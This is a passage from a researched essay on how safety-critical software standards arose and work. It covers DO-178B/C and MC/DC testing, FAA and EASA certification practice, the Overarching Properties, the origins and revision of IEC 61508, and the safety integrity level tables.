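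That description comes from *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994). Chilenski and Miller, who worked for Boeing and for Rockwell's Collins avionics business, wrote that the criterion met a need for extensive testing of complex logic in safety-critical software. Their paper appeared two years after DO-178B, so it explained a requirement that already applied. Boeing's interest extended to other coverage measures. *Formal specification tools for test coverage analysis* (Chilenski and Newcomb, 1994) described a prototype tool that supported analysis for 21 coverage criteria.

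LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, says its chief executive, Mike Hennell, played a key part in getting the structural coverage objectives into the standard. If that is true, at least one advocate of the requirement had a commercial interest in it as well as expertise.

None of these papers names the person who proposed MC/DC to the committee or reports whether the FAA insisted on it. They do show that engineers at regulated companies developed and defended a strict measure, which gives some support to the view that industry expertise produced the standard's rigour. However, authorities were already applying DO-178A, which required structural testing without defining it, so companies that accepted MC/DC were exchanging a vague obligation for a definite one.

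Many DO-178B users still struggled with MC/DC. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75% of respondents called MC/DC difficult and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. In response to this confusion, four people from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA wrote a tutorial with FAA support. It appeared in 2001, more than eight years after DO-178B, and took a book's length to explain a requirement that fills one line in a table. *Appendix C of DOT/FAA/AR-01/18*, Holloway's 2020 message to a system safety mailing list, adds that Chilenski's study came out of the same project and that some of the project's material went into DO-248C.

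### The HETE-2 experiment

Critics said MC/DC was expensive and found few important errors. They offered no data, since companies rarely publish details of their testing. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried to supply some data in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2*.

They used the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The program was about 6,000 lines of C and controlled which way the spacecraft pointed. It had ten modes, from tumbling after release from the rocket to normal operation by day and night. A software failure could have lost the satellite, so the stakes were similar to those in avionics, although with nobody on board.

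The testers first worked from the specification, using a simulator that supplied sunlight, magnetic fields and the satellite's motion. For each mode, they checked the switching logic, the measured parameters and the mode's basic task. They then used coverage tools to find code that these tests had not exercised to the MC/DC standard, and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. They ran the tests on a workstation because the satellite's processor had no simulator. This departed from DO-178B, which requires this kind of testing in the target environment.

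The first stage found many errors, including a threshold a thousand times too large. The coverage analysis then showed that much of the unexercised code handled faults such as failed sensors, impossible mode numbers and clock errors. It also revealed unneeded functions, which the team removed.

The most interesting error involved the solar paddles. An early version of the program recorded their state as 0 for stowed or 1 for deployed. The designers later used four bits to monitor four paddles separately, so "all deployed" became 15, but several places in the code still checked for 1. With its paddles deployed, the satellite would have used the figures for its stowed shape to calculate how it would turn. The two sets of figures were so similar that nothing looked wrong in the simulations. The testers found the error only because they couldn't make the condition true.

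Most of the additional tests showed that the software was correct, but some revealed further errors. When one sun sensor reported an error, the program discarded the readings from all the sun sensors. This was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a sensor that had failed permanently. Another test, which selected an invalid magnetometer, crashed the program.

Dupuy and Leveson concluded that the extra tests had found important errors, and their examples support this. They offer less evidence for MC/DC over the weaker measures. They describe one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and they admit that it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle error, although they argue that this was luck, since the result depended on the code using "or" rather than "and". Simulating more sensor failures in the first stage might have revealed some of the other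 errors earlier.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of total testing time. That figure covers all the structural coverage work, not just the step from decision coverage to MC/DC. That step took little extra effort in this program because only 11% of its decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had kept decisions simple by nesting "if" statements. Dupuy and Leveson noted that this style makes MC/DC easier to achieve but is prone to error, and they had found such an error in the switching logic of one mode. They called their study a single data point and asked for more data.

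Chilenski introduced artificial faults into logical expressions and checked whether test sets satisfying MC/DC would detect them. The tests detected many of the faults but not all. He judged that MC/DC gave a high chance of detection for the number of tests, especially compared with statement or decision coverage. He did not try to determine whether the faults it catches justify its cost.

More recent papers are mostly about producing and measuring the tests. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) covers expressions in which no condition appears twice. *EQ-Robin* (2025) presents a way to generate several minimal sets, so a team has alternatives if it cannot run some of the tests. It also notes that satisfying MC/DC may not be enough if nobody can observe a condition's effect, for instance because later code overwrites the result. Tools have also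 become easier to get. The free coverage tool in the HETE-2 study could not measure MC/DC, but *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes support for it in a widely used free compiler. This work should make MC/DC less laborious, but it doesn't show how many real faults the measure catches.

### The argument over naming a method

Elliott's complaint about MC/DC was part of a wider criticism that DO-178B is not goal-oriented enough. An objective such as showing that code meets its requirements lets a team choose its method. But in practice a team must satisfy MC/DC even if it has other good evidence that its logic is right, such as a different coverage measure.

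The tutorial's distinction between measures and methods answers part of this. DO-178B fixes how a team measures its tests, but the team can use any requirements-based tests that achieve the required coverage. DO-333, the later supplement on formal methods, also lets teams use mathematical proof to justify less testing. Elliott was still right that the committee chose the measure and that applicants cannot easily substitute their own.

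The better defence of MC/DC is that an outsider can check the result. Chilenski argued that judgements of whether requirements-based tests are adequate rest mostly on rules of thumb and opinion, so what is enough on one project may be too little on another. With MC/DC, an inspector can work out on paper, from a decision and its tests, whether each condition has its pair of tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give a five-step method for doing this without a coverage tool. After the disputes over DO-178A, this was very useful to both sides.

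In practice, people have interpreted the requirement in different ways. DO-178B's definition requires a tester to change one condition while holding all the others fixed, and it counts each appearance of a repeated condition separately. In (A and B) or (A and C), a tester cannot change the first A without also changing the second. Chilenski examined a looser version, called masking MC/DC, in which other conditions may change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. He found it almost as good at detecting errors and recommended it as the standard form. By then, companies had used several interpretations in certifying aircraft. Certification authorities also issued a position paper, *What is a "Decision" in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, because people disagreed about what "decision" covered.

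A programmer can also change the amount of testing required without changing what the program does. The tutorial compares the single decision (B or C) and D with a version that first stores the result of B or C and then combines it with D. Three tests can satisfy MC/DC for the two-step version, but the same three don't satisfy it for the single decision, which needs a test with B false and both C and D true. An inspector who looks only at the coverage percentage would not see the difference.

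Most teams rely on tools to produce that percentage. The FAA ran a prototype set of checks on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest checking a tool's results with their paper method. This is practical for a sample of decisions, but not for all the logic in an airliner.

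## How aviation law made a voluntary document the normal route to approval

The airworthiness rules for airliners do not mention DO-178C, but developers and authorities typically rely on it, according to *Abstraction Layer* (2023), a report by a joint EASA and FAA task force. A company may propose another way to get its software approved, but the law and the practice built on it give most companies little reason to try.

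### From the airworthiness certificate to the software level

US law forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. An airline's aircraft generally needs a standard certificate. That certificate depends on a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*).

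To get a type certificate, the applicant has to show that the design meets the relevant airworthiness rules, which for an airliner are in part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. According to the FAA notice *N 8110.120*, the applicant shows how the design complies and certifies that it does, and the FAA examines the evidence and makes its own finding. The burden of proof is therefore on the applicant, who has not earned a certificate if the evidence leaves the FAA unsure.

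The most important rule for software is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers the safety of aircraft systems. Under it, the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable the failure must be, and a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable. The European rule, CS 25.1309, uses the same scale. Neither rule specifies how to develop software. Testing cannot establish so low a probability for software, so applicants cannot demonstrate compliance with numbers alone, and DO-178 gives them and regulators another basis for approval.

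The rule for engines, 14 CFR 33.28(g), is more explicit. It requires the applicant to minimise software errors by using "a method, approved by the FAA", that suits how critical the software's functions are, but it does not specify which method. Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021) quote the rule in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, a case study by engineers from industry and NASA.

Before applying DO-178, the applicant needs a software level, which comes from the safety assessment of the whole system. Engineers work out how each function could fail and classify the effects, and the severity of those effects sets the minimum level. The FAA keeps some control over this step because it can publish its own rule linking failure severity to software level, which overrides the corresponding section of DO-178C. This prevents a committee from quietly weakening the requirements by redefining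 the levels.

### What the circular commits each side to

The FAA recognised DO-178B on 11 January 1993, less than six weeks after its date of issue. It recognised DO-178C 19 months after that document was issued. The current recognition is in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), also called AC 20-115D. This is an advisory circular, a form of guidance that the FAA states is neither mandatory nor a regulation.

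An "acceptable means" is a method that the FAA will accept as showing the software's compliance, provided the applicant carries it out properly. It is "not the only means", so the applicant may propose another, but an applicant who chooses the circular's method must follow it "in all applicable respects". Otherwise, a company could meet the easier objectives and skip MC/DC on the grounds that the document was voluntary. Because of the word "applicable", a level D team may leave out what only level A requires, but it must satisfy every objective for its own level and produce the records to prove it.

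The previous version of the FAA's circular, *AC 20-115C* (2013), stated that it did not oblige the FAA to approve any data. The FAA has also added requirements of its own. For example, if software can be loaded into equipment already on the aircraft, the developer has to protect the software against corrupted or partial loading.

A developer with a working DO-178B process may still use it on new projects if the process has no known deficiencies, has not changed significantly, and has already produced software for a certified product at the same level or higher. The developer may not then claim to have met DO-178C. This exception spares experienced companies a costly change, but it also means a new standard does not immediately replace the old one.

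European regulators considered copying the whole standard into their own guidance. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2013/026/R* (2013) gives copyright as one reason for rejecting this option. EASA decided to refer to ED-12C instead, after receiving 122 comments from 19 parties, who broadly agreed with recognising the new edition but wanted a proper transition. The standard therefore remains a private product for sale, despite its great practical force in public law. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that its research team had to join RTCA to read the standard.

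AC 20-115D also covers companies that never apply for a type certificate. A technical standard order is an FAA minimum standard for a kind of equipment, such as a map display. A manufacturer authorised under the order can make the equipment for many aircraft, although each installation still needs approval. Under the circular, the FAA accepts DO-178C for the software in such equipment, and EASA does the same in Europe under its own version.

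RTCA's committees can often tell in advance which FAA document will cite their work. In a December 2025 status table, the FAA listed RTCA documents still in preparation next to the circular or order that would cite them. For example, the order for electronic map displays was due to cite a document on terrain and obstacle data. People drafting such a document know that it will probably set the terms of a future approval.

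### Plans, reviews and delegated inspectors

Checking begins before the team writes much code. The applicant submits a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which describes the software, its level and how the team will meet each objective. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, describe this stage as a negotiation about activities, because the standard has already fixed the goals. The applicant must later show that the team did what it agreed to, and reports the result, including any departures from the plan, in a final Software Accomplishment Summary.

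Reviewers traditionally look at a project after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. A mistake in the plan is cheaper to fix at the first review than after years of work. Reviewers can also follow a sample of requirements through the design and code to the tests. The FAA can ask for any of the underlying records, but it doesn't join every project. If it chooses not to take part, an applicant that has produced the required data can treat the objectives on liaison with the authority as satisfied.

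Designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA authorises to examine evidence on its behalf, do much of the detailed checking. Some are consultants, and others are employees of the company whose work they check. The arrangement gives the FAA far more expertise than it could easily employ, but it creates a conflict of interest. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes the authority's role as overseeing these evaluators and their processes.

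The FAA can take delegated powers back. It withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency fully restored both powers in July 2026, after Boeing and government inspectors had alternated weeks for months and reached similar findings. Those powers concerned finished aircraft, not software approval.

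A common standard also helps when a manufacturer exports. The importing country's authority must approve the design, but agreements between authorities let it rely on much of the first authority's work. This is easier when both accept the same evidence. During EASA's 2013 consultation, some companies asked it to wait for the FAA's circular and copy the text. EASA declined because the two legal systems differ, but it kept the technical content equivalent.

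Under the FAA's *Certification Authorities for Propulsion Products (CAPP)*, engine and propeller specialists from several authorities also publish joint decisions on narrower questions. An applicant can cite one of these decisions instead of going through the FAA's usual paperwork for an unsettled question, including on imported products. The decisions are not binding, and applicants can propose something else.

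### The price of doing something else

The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) explains how an applicant can propose a different method to replace all or part of the standard. The applicant must describe the intent of each objective it wants to replace and show how the new method meets that intent. The evidence can include research findings and industry practice, but the new method must provide the same level of assurance as DO-178B.

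That test was awkward because nobody had measured how much assurance DO-178B provides, so applicants had no figure to match. They also couldn't easily look up the intent of each objective, because the FAA issued the circular in January 2011, eleven months before DO-248C supplied the committee's rationale.

The FAA also wants agreement before the applicant starts using the alternative. Its staff normally write an issue paper, which records an unusual certification question and how the FAA and the applicant resolve it. Even a modest departure from familiar practice can require one. The FAA (2025) tells engine makers that they may need an issue paper if they use model-based development under DO-178B, which does not address the technique. Inman and colleagues report that a bill before Congress would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue paper process, which suggests that applicants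 find the process burdensome.

An alternative proposed late may delay the project. The FAA also warns that other authorities may reject a method it has accepted. EASA approves alternatives for each product or piece of equipment, so approval for one aircraft does not cover the next. A company using DO-178 avoids these risks. It has to prove only that it has met the standard's objectives, not that the standard is good.

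These obstacles probably explain the standard's dominance better than satisfaction with it does. The EASA and FAA task force noted anecdotal complaints that current standards were inflexible, prescriptive and burdensome. Between 2019 and 2023, it responded by developing twenty criteria for judging standards from other industries and trying them on one such standard. The criteria could make alternatives easier to assess, but the task force derived them from DO-178C, its hardware counterpart and the agencies' own guidance, so a rival standard will still have to follow many of the same principles.

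### The Overarching Properties

The most serious attempt to open another route had the FAA's support from the start. In December 2015 the agency invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on reducing the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems to a few general ones. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three that emerged:

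- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An applicant who showed all three properties would not need to meet DO-178C's list, although companies that preferred the list could keep using it. At the first public presentation, in Texas in September 2016, reactions ranged from anger to eagerness. Patmos' *Overarching Properties*, an account from a consultancy whose founder took part, reports that in 2017 the FAA aimed to recognise the properties as an acceptable means of compliance. Several authorities outside the United States had reservations.

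Holloway conceded that nobody had conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. Supporters had challenged doubters to imagine a product that had all three and still deserved rejection, and by 2019 nobody had come up with an example. He also pointed out that nobody had proved DO-178C sufficient, although it had a long and impressive record. His reply is fair in theory, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a real aircraft has good reason to prefer DO-178C because of that record.

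The working group found it harder to decide how an authority would know that a product had the properties. It spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for this, until European case studies exposed deficiencies in them. It then turned to explicit arguments, in which the applicant states why the evidence justifies believing that the product has each property. Wasson and Holloway (2022) published a guide to these arguments, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*.

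Regulators have more work to do when an applicant submits an argument instead of following DO-178C. Experts have already accepted the reasoning behind DO-178C's objectives, so an official need only check that the applicant met them. An official applying the properties must also judge the reasoning. Daw and colleagues reported worries that every applicant might submit a different kind of argument, making decisions slow and inconsistent. They proposed using DO-178C for most of a drone's software and an argument for just one part, a model that predicts the drone's movement. The authority would raise objections to the planned argument until it and the applicant agreed, then repeat the process with the finished version.

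*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also criticizes the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance without further refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, so that the properties can apply to technology that existing standards do not cover. They list more than a dozen case studies, including drones, code generators and an auxiliary power unit controller. These show that engineers can build the arguments, but Daw and Holloway do not report that any authority has certified an aircraft based on one.

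In 2021 Daw and colleagues still hoped for an FAA circular recognising the properties. None appears in the FAA's list of guidance, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, last updated in May 2024. As of July 2026, the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a basis for an alternative, according to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The stated purpose was also narrower, to assure software that existing standards cannot handle, such as machine learning. After more than ten years of work, the properties are a useful way of thinking about safety but not a second general route to approval.

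### Where the force came from

The FAA could refuse certificates throughout those ten years, and it was sponsoring the alternative itself. Its power therefore explains why applicants need evidence it will accept, but not why they choose DO-178. They choose it because it gives them a finite list that delegated inspectors can check and foreign authorities recognise. Its long use also helps, since each approval makes the next one more predictable.

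Still, companies comply mostly because the regulator can refuse approval. Without that power, a company running late could drop the most expensive objectives and answer only to its customers. The regulator can also use it to correct a committee's work. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA accepted a consensus standard for small aeroplanes from another standards body, ASTM International, but only with changes the FAA specified.

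Legal power did not guarantee a demanding standard, however. The FAA could already refuse a certificate in 1982, but the first version of DO-178, published that year, was undemanding. The detailed list that the law now makes hard to avoid came ten years later.

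## How British guidance, German classes and IEC working groups produced IEC 61508

No single authority can refuse to approve the refineries, presses, boilers and railway signals that IEC 61508 covers, as the FAA can with aircraft. Regulators still played a large part in writing the standard. It grew partly out of guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and an HSE official chaired one of the two groups that drafted it. German and American engineers also contributed their own documents.

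### HSE's guidelines

For years, plant operators let computers run a process but did not trust them to keep it safe. They relied instead on relief valves, vents and trip systems built from electrical relays, according to *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), a paper from HSE. During the 1980s companies began using computers for safety too, because computers could do more and cost less over a system's life. The early results were often poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which describes IEC 61508 when it was still a draft, lists careless planning, inadequate safety requirements, bad workmanship and documents that did not match what was in the plant.

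HSE first addressed the subject in 1981 with a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, on how traditional approaches to safety would have to change. It consulted widely on three draft documents in August 1984, according to *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (Bell, 1986). "Programmable electronic systems" was HSE's term for computer-based control and protection equipment. HSE published its guidelines in June 1987 (Bell, Clark and Pearson, *Safety related programmable electronic systems*, 1988).

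Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* describes the six steps in the guidelines. Designers assessed the hazards, identified the safety requirements, decided how much safety the plant needed, designed the system, audited it with a questionnaire and checked the result against the specification. IEC 61508 follows much the same order. Jones, who also worked for HSE, advised companies to assume that software would contain faults and to design the whole system accordingly.

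HSE developed the detailed guidelines with industry and academia, and gave them no legal weight. Jones described them as one code of good practice, which companies could adapt or replace with something equally effective. Companies still had some reason to read them, because inspectors compared each company's system with the guidelines and could act under the general duties in British safety law if they found a danger that the company would not remove.

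### What Germany and the United States contributed

The German pre-standard DIN V 19250 (1989) introduced the risk graph, a chart for grading risks that leads from a description of a hazard to one of eight requirement classes. Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023), a history centred on the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, matches most of these classes to the SILs that replaced them.

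| German requirement class | Harm the class covers | Later SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Minor damage to plant and property | 1 |
| 4 | Major damage to plant, injury to people | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | Injuries and some deaths | 3 |
| 7 | Many deaths and severe pollution | 4 |

The list gives no SIL for the lowest or highest class. It is also only a rough guide, because the level required under IEC 61508 depends on more than how bad the harm could be.

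A companion document, DIN V VDE 0801, covered the computers themselves. It was still a draft in 1995, but Brazendale reports that TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, was already using its detailed requirements to certify safety controllers for industrial plants. The hardware part of IEC 61508 resembles the hardware sections of VDE 0801.

The Pepperl+Fuchs history begins with a 1960s German guideline on plant safety, but it credits the Seveso disaster of July 1976 with speeding up the work that led to IEC 61508. A chemical plant north of Milan released dioxin over 1,800 hectares, and stricter rules for chemical plants followed. But the plant had no automatic cooling or warning system, so the accident was a stronger reason to require such systems than to regulate how people program them.

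In the United States, the Instrument Society of America's S84 committee was writing a standard for safety systems in process plants. By 1995 the standard was nearly finished and closely matched the IEC draft, although it placed less emphasis on how companies manage safety. The 61508 Association's *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024) also lists guidance from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, in 1989 and from the American chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1992. Neither of these industry bodies is a regulator, which suggests that some companies wanted common rules for their own reasons.

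Accounts differ on who contributed most. HSE's staff describe the standard as a continuation of HSE's work. *functional safety evolution*, by exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, says that much of the input came from S84 and VDE 0801. It credits HSE with "some influence", mainly through its studies of accident causes, which promoted the idea of a safety lifecycle, in which a team manages a system's safety from first concept to decommissioning. The accounts are compatible if HSE supplied more of the overall structure and the Germans and Americans more of the technical detail.

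### The working groups and their drafts

In September 1985 the IEC set up a task group to decide whether an international standard for safety-critical computer systems was feasible. Ron Bell of HSE chaired it and, according to Ron Bell Consulting, then chaired one of the two working groups that wrote the standard. Working Group 9 dealt with software and Working Group 10 with systems as a whole. Both belonged to subcommittee 65A, which handles general questions about industrial measurement and control.

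Brazendale says that feedback on HSE's 1987 guidelines showed a demand for a general standard and led to the IEC project. That can't be the full explanation, because the task group started almost two years before HSE published the guidelines. HSE's consultation in 1984 may have revealed the demand earlier, or Bell and others may have seen that several countries were about to write incompatible rules.

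The British government supported the effort. In June 1990, a minister told Parliament that it was encouraging national and international standards for safety-related software (Hansard, *safety critical software*). Manufacturers were also involved. Bell, of HSE, and Smith, of the safety controller maker Triplex, presented their *Overview of Draft IEC International Standard* (1991) at a conference on offshore safety in Aberdeen.

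By 1995 the draft, then numbered IEC 1508, had the seven parts of the present standard. (IEC later added 60000 to its standards' numbers.) It was already strict. Brazendale explains that, for the two highest SILs, it accepted a calculated prediction of reliability only if the components had a long record of use in comparable systems, with accurate failure data from that use.

The draft did not specify how safe a plant had to be, because the working groups treated that as a legal question outside their scope. This probably made agreement much easier, since a British chemical company and a German inspector could accept the same method without first settling how many deaths per year are tolerable. It also meant that a strict text could have mild consequences for a company whose national law or own risk assessment required little.

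IEC 61508 is therefore weaker evidence of what committees can do without a regulator than its wide scope suggests. No regulator had to approve the text as the FAA approves a means of compliance. But HSE, the British regulator, had drafted one of its main sources and supplied a chairman, and everyone involved knew that HSE's inspectors would probably use the standard.

### How IEC votes

IEC's members are national committees with one vote each, so a company with staff on several of them can influence several countries' votes. In Britain, a subcommittee of BSI, the national standards body, prepares the country's position on 65A's work. The organisations that can nominate people to this subcommittee include the 61508 Association, whose members work on safety systems in various roles.

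National committees first comment on a committee draft, and the drafters must respond. The committees then vote on a revised text, which is the last stage at which they can request technical changes, and finally on a text that they can only accept or reject. Under the procedural rules that IEC shares with ISO, the other large international standards body, a final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If thirty committees vote, eight can block a text. This is less demanding than the near-unanimity that the DO-178C committee required, although a chairman who expects trouble will usually keep negotiating until support is well above two-thirds.

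Dates for the first edition vary. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) gives 1997, and a version of Part 1 from IEC is dated 5 December 1997. exida puts the first approval by vote in 1998, the year IEC published Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5. IEC published Part 2, on hardware, and the last two volumes of guidance in 2000, about fifteen years after the task group first met.

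IEC made IEC 61508 a basic safety publication, which creates a duty for other IEC committees but not for companies. A committee writing a standard for a particular industry or product must use IEC 61508 wherever it applies, and so cannot invent an incompatible scheme for safety-related control systems. It can still adapt the requirements. The 2025 draft allows such committees to drop some requirements for simple systems if dependable field experience justifies it. When IEC circulated that draft, it listed 21 other committees and subcommittees as interested, including those for railways, medical equipment and nuclear instruments.

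The duty had effects before the first edition was complete. In 1995 Brazendale reported that thirteen countries had agreed to work on a version for process plants, and that the terms of reference required it to conform to IEC 1508. A demanding text with this status can spread to industries whose own committees might not have written one, although those committees can negotiate and have done so.

### The 34 incidents

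The draft's most unusual feature was its combination of technical and management requirements. Quality standards such as ISO 9001 covered procedures, and most equipment standards covered tests. To justify this combination, Brazendale used an HSE analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. HSE published the analysis in 1995 and kept it unchanged in the second edition of *Out of control* (2003).

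HSE identified the primary cause of each incident and the stage of the system's life at which it arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the number of incidents is easy to calculate.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
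| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In some cases nobody had analysed the plant's hazards well enough. In others the designers had not considered how a critical failure of the control system would affect what they were specifying. Testing at the end of a project would not have helped, because it only checks a system against its specification. If the specification is wrong, the system passes and is still dangerous. A company has to prevent such mistakes earlier, through planning, review and competent staff, and Brazendale saw this as the reason the standard should cover management.

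The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that 60% of the failures were built in before the system went into use, and FMLink gives about three-fifths, but the figures for specification, design and installation add up to 65%. Brazendale wrote that most control system failures may have their root cause in specification. This claims more than the published percentages support, because specification accounts for 15 out of 34, which is the largest group but not a majority.

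Brazendale acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistically significant results and warned against generalising from them to all control systems. He noted, however, that several studies of software had also found specification errors to be the main source of faults. HSE looked only at systems that had failed, so the analysis also cannot show how often well-specified systems fail, or how many accidents better management would prevent.

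An earlier HSE log gives some support. Jones had about fifty reports from a few months in the late 1980s. About half involved software problems, which included inadequate specifications as well as programming mistakes. About a third involved maintenance, and about a third involved the way operators and computers exchanged information. Only a tenth came from faults in computer hardware. The categories overlap, and the log came from the same agency, but it suggests that a standard concerned only with component reliability would have missed most of the problems. The committee had modest evidence for its most distinctive requirements and relied on judgement for the rest.

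### The third edition and the fight over cybersecurity

IEC published a second edition on 30 April 2010. Bell had again chaired one of the two teams responsible. In 2017 IEC asked for comments on that edition. Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, belonged to both of the new maintenance teams. His message to a system safety mailing list, *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019), reports that national committees sent somewhat more than 250 comments and that the teams formed over twenty task groups to deal with them. It adds that the teams put off formally declaring that a revision was under way, because they would then have had only two years to finish it.

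Cybersecurity caused one of the hardest disputes. An attacker who alters the program in a safety controller can disable a plant's protection as effectively as any fault. The 2010 edition dealt with this in only a couple of places, which some national committees thought inadequate. The disagreement was over whether IEC 61508 should require a cybersecurity analysis. Nearly everyone agreed that it should not explain how to do one, since other standards do.

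The 2010 text of IEC 61508 recommended a cybersecurity analysis as part of the hazard analysis, and Ladkin proposed making it compulsory. Developers would also have to write requirements to deal with the weaknesses they found, meet those requirements and document the result. The rival proposal was to remove cybersecurity from the hazard analysis and the requirements. Its supporters compared cybersecurity with electrical safety, which IEC 61508 leaves to separate standards.

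In a second message, *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, Ladkin (2019) gave a less flattering explanation for the rival proposal, saying that some large companies had separate departments for safety and security and wanted the standards kept separate to match. He also objected to relying on IEC 62443, the only cybersecurity standard that IEC 61508 cited, because it was written for industrial automation. A railway specialist had told a conference that its approach can't work for trains, because signalling equipment is spread along a whole line and can't be fenced and patrolled.

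Ladkin also thought the expertise on standards committees was often well below what outsiders would expect. He objected that the committee did not discuss such questions openly, although the requirements on hazard analysis contained no intellectual property to protect. He proposed that three independent senior scientists review each standard before publication, and that IEC publish their reviews so that people could see whether special interests had influenced them.

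Andrew Banks, another member of the mailing list, replied that anyone can join the panel of their national standards body, and that national bodies comment and vote on the late drafts. Ladkin answered that this does not ensure that a committee hears valid criticism or acts on it, and said that he had seen it fail several times. He calculated that taking part cost him about £6,000 a year in travel to IEC meetings and a further €2,000 or more for German committee meetings, and that the meetings took 20 to 22 working days. He put the total, including the value of his time, at about €23,000 a year. Over the nominal four or five years of a revision, that is roughly €100,000, compared with €6,000 for three referees for a day.

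Ladkin was on one side of the dispute, so his account of the other side's motives needs some caution, but his figures are harder to dismiss. A right to take part is worth much less to an independent critic than to a company that can treat €100,000 as an ordinary business expense. When RTCA's committees had to meet in public, a critic could at least find out what they were arguing about.

Banks and Ladkin disagreed more about procedure than about substance. Banks preferred the approach of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, which requires developers to consider how safety and security interact but gives no further detail. Ladkin supported that too, provided the text also stated when and how to consider security and what records to keep.

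The outcome was a compromise. The draft that IEC circulated for a vote between February and May 2025 kept binding requirements on security in the hazard analysis but set none for later stages. It added that if an assessment found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, protective measures were essential throughout the system's life. That sentence is missing from IEC's summary of the final text of Part 1, which refers readers to IEC 62443 and other documents for the rest. The attempt to remove security completely failed. Ladkin seems to have kept the analysis he wanted in the hazard phase, but not a binding duty in IEC 61508 to turn its findings into security requirements and meet them.

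In other areas the third edition requires more than the second. Part 1 has more detailed requirements on staff competence and sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a system. It also clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. In Part 3, IEC (2026) lists clearer requirements on formal methods at every stage of software development. Unlike the DO-178C committee, the maintenance teams were evidently free to change how demanding the standard was.

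The final votes on Parts 1, 2, 5 and 7 closed in November 2026, about nine years after the call for comments. IEC had not published the new edition by early December and still listed Part 1 as in development. The 2010 text therefore remains in force, including the cybersecurity recommendation that some national committees called inadequate in 2017.

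## How safety integrity levels turn risk into design requirements

After a company decides how much risk it can tolerate, IEC 61508 uses a safety integrity level (SIL) to turn that target into requirements for hardware, software and the people who check them. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) depicts the process as a bow tie, in which the risk assessment narrows to a single SIL and then widens into rules for developing the system.

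### From hazard to SIL

Engineers start with the equipment that creates the danger, such as a reactor or a press, and its ordinary control system. They identify each hazardous event, estimate how often it would happen without any protection and how much harm it would do, and compare that risk with the level the company can tolerate. The difference is the necessary risk reduction. A redesign or a relief valve may provide some of it, and safety functions have to provide the rest. Each safety function is assigned a safety integrity level (SIL).

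Fowler (2022) acknowledges in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that the unprotected risk can be hard to estimate. IEC 61508 does not prescribe a method, so a company may calculate the risk numerically or use a chart that grades severity and likelihood in words. Both methods lead to the same four safety integrity levels.

| SIL | Functions that act occasionally: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Functions that act often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
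|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

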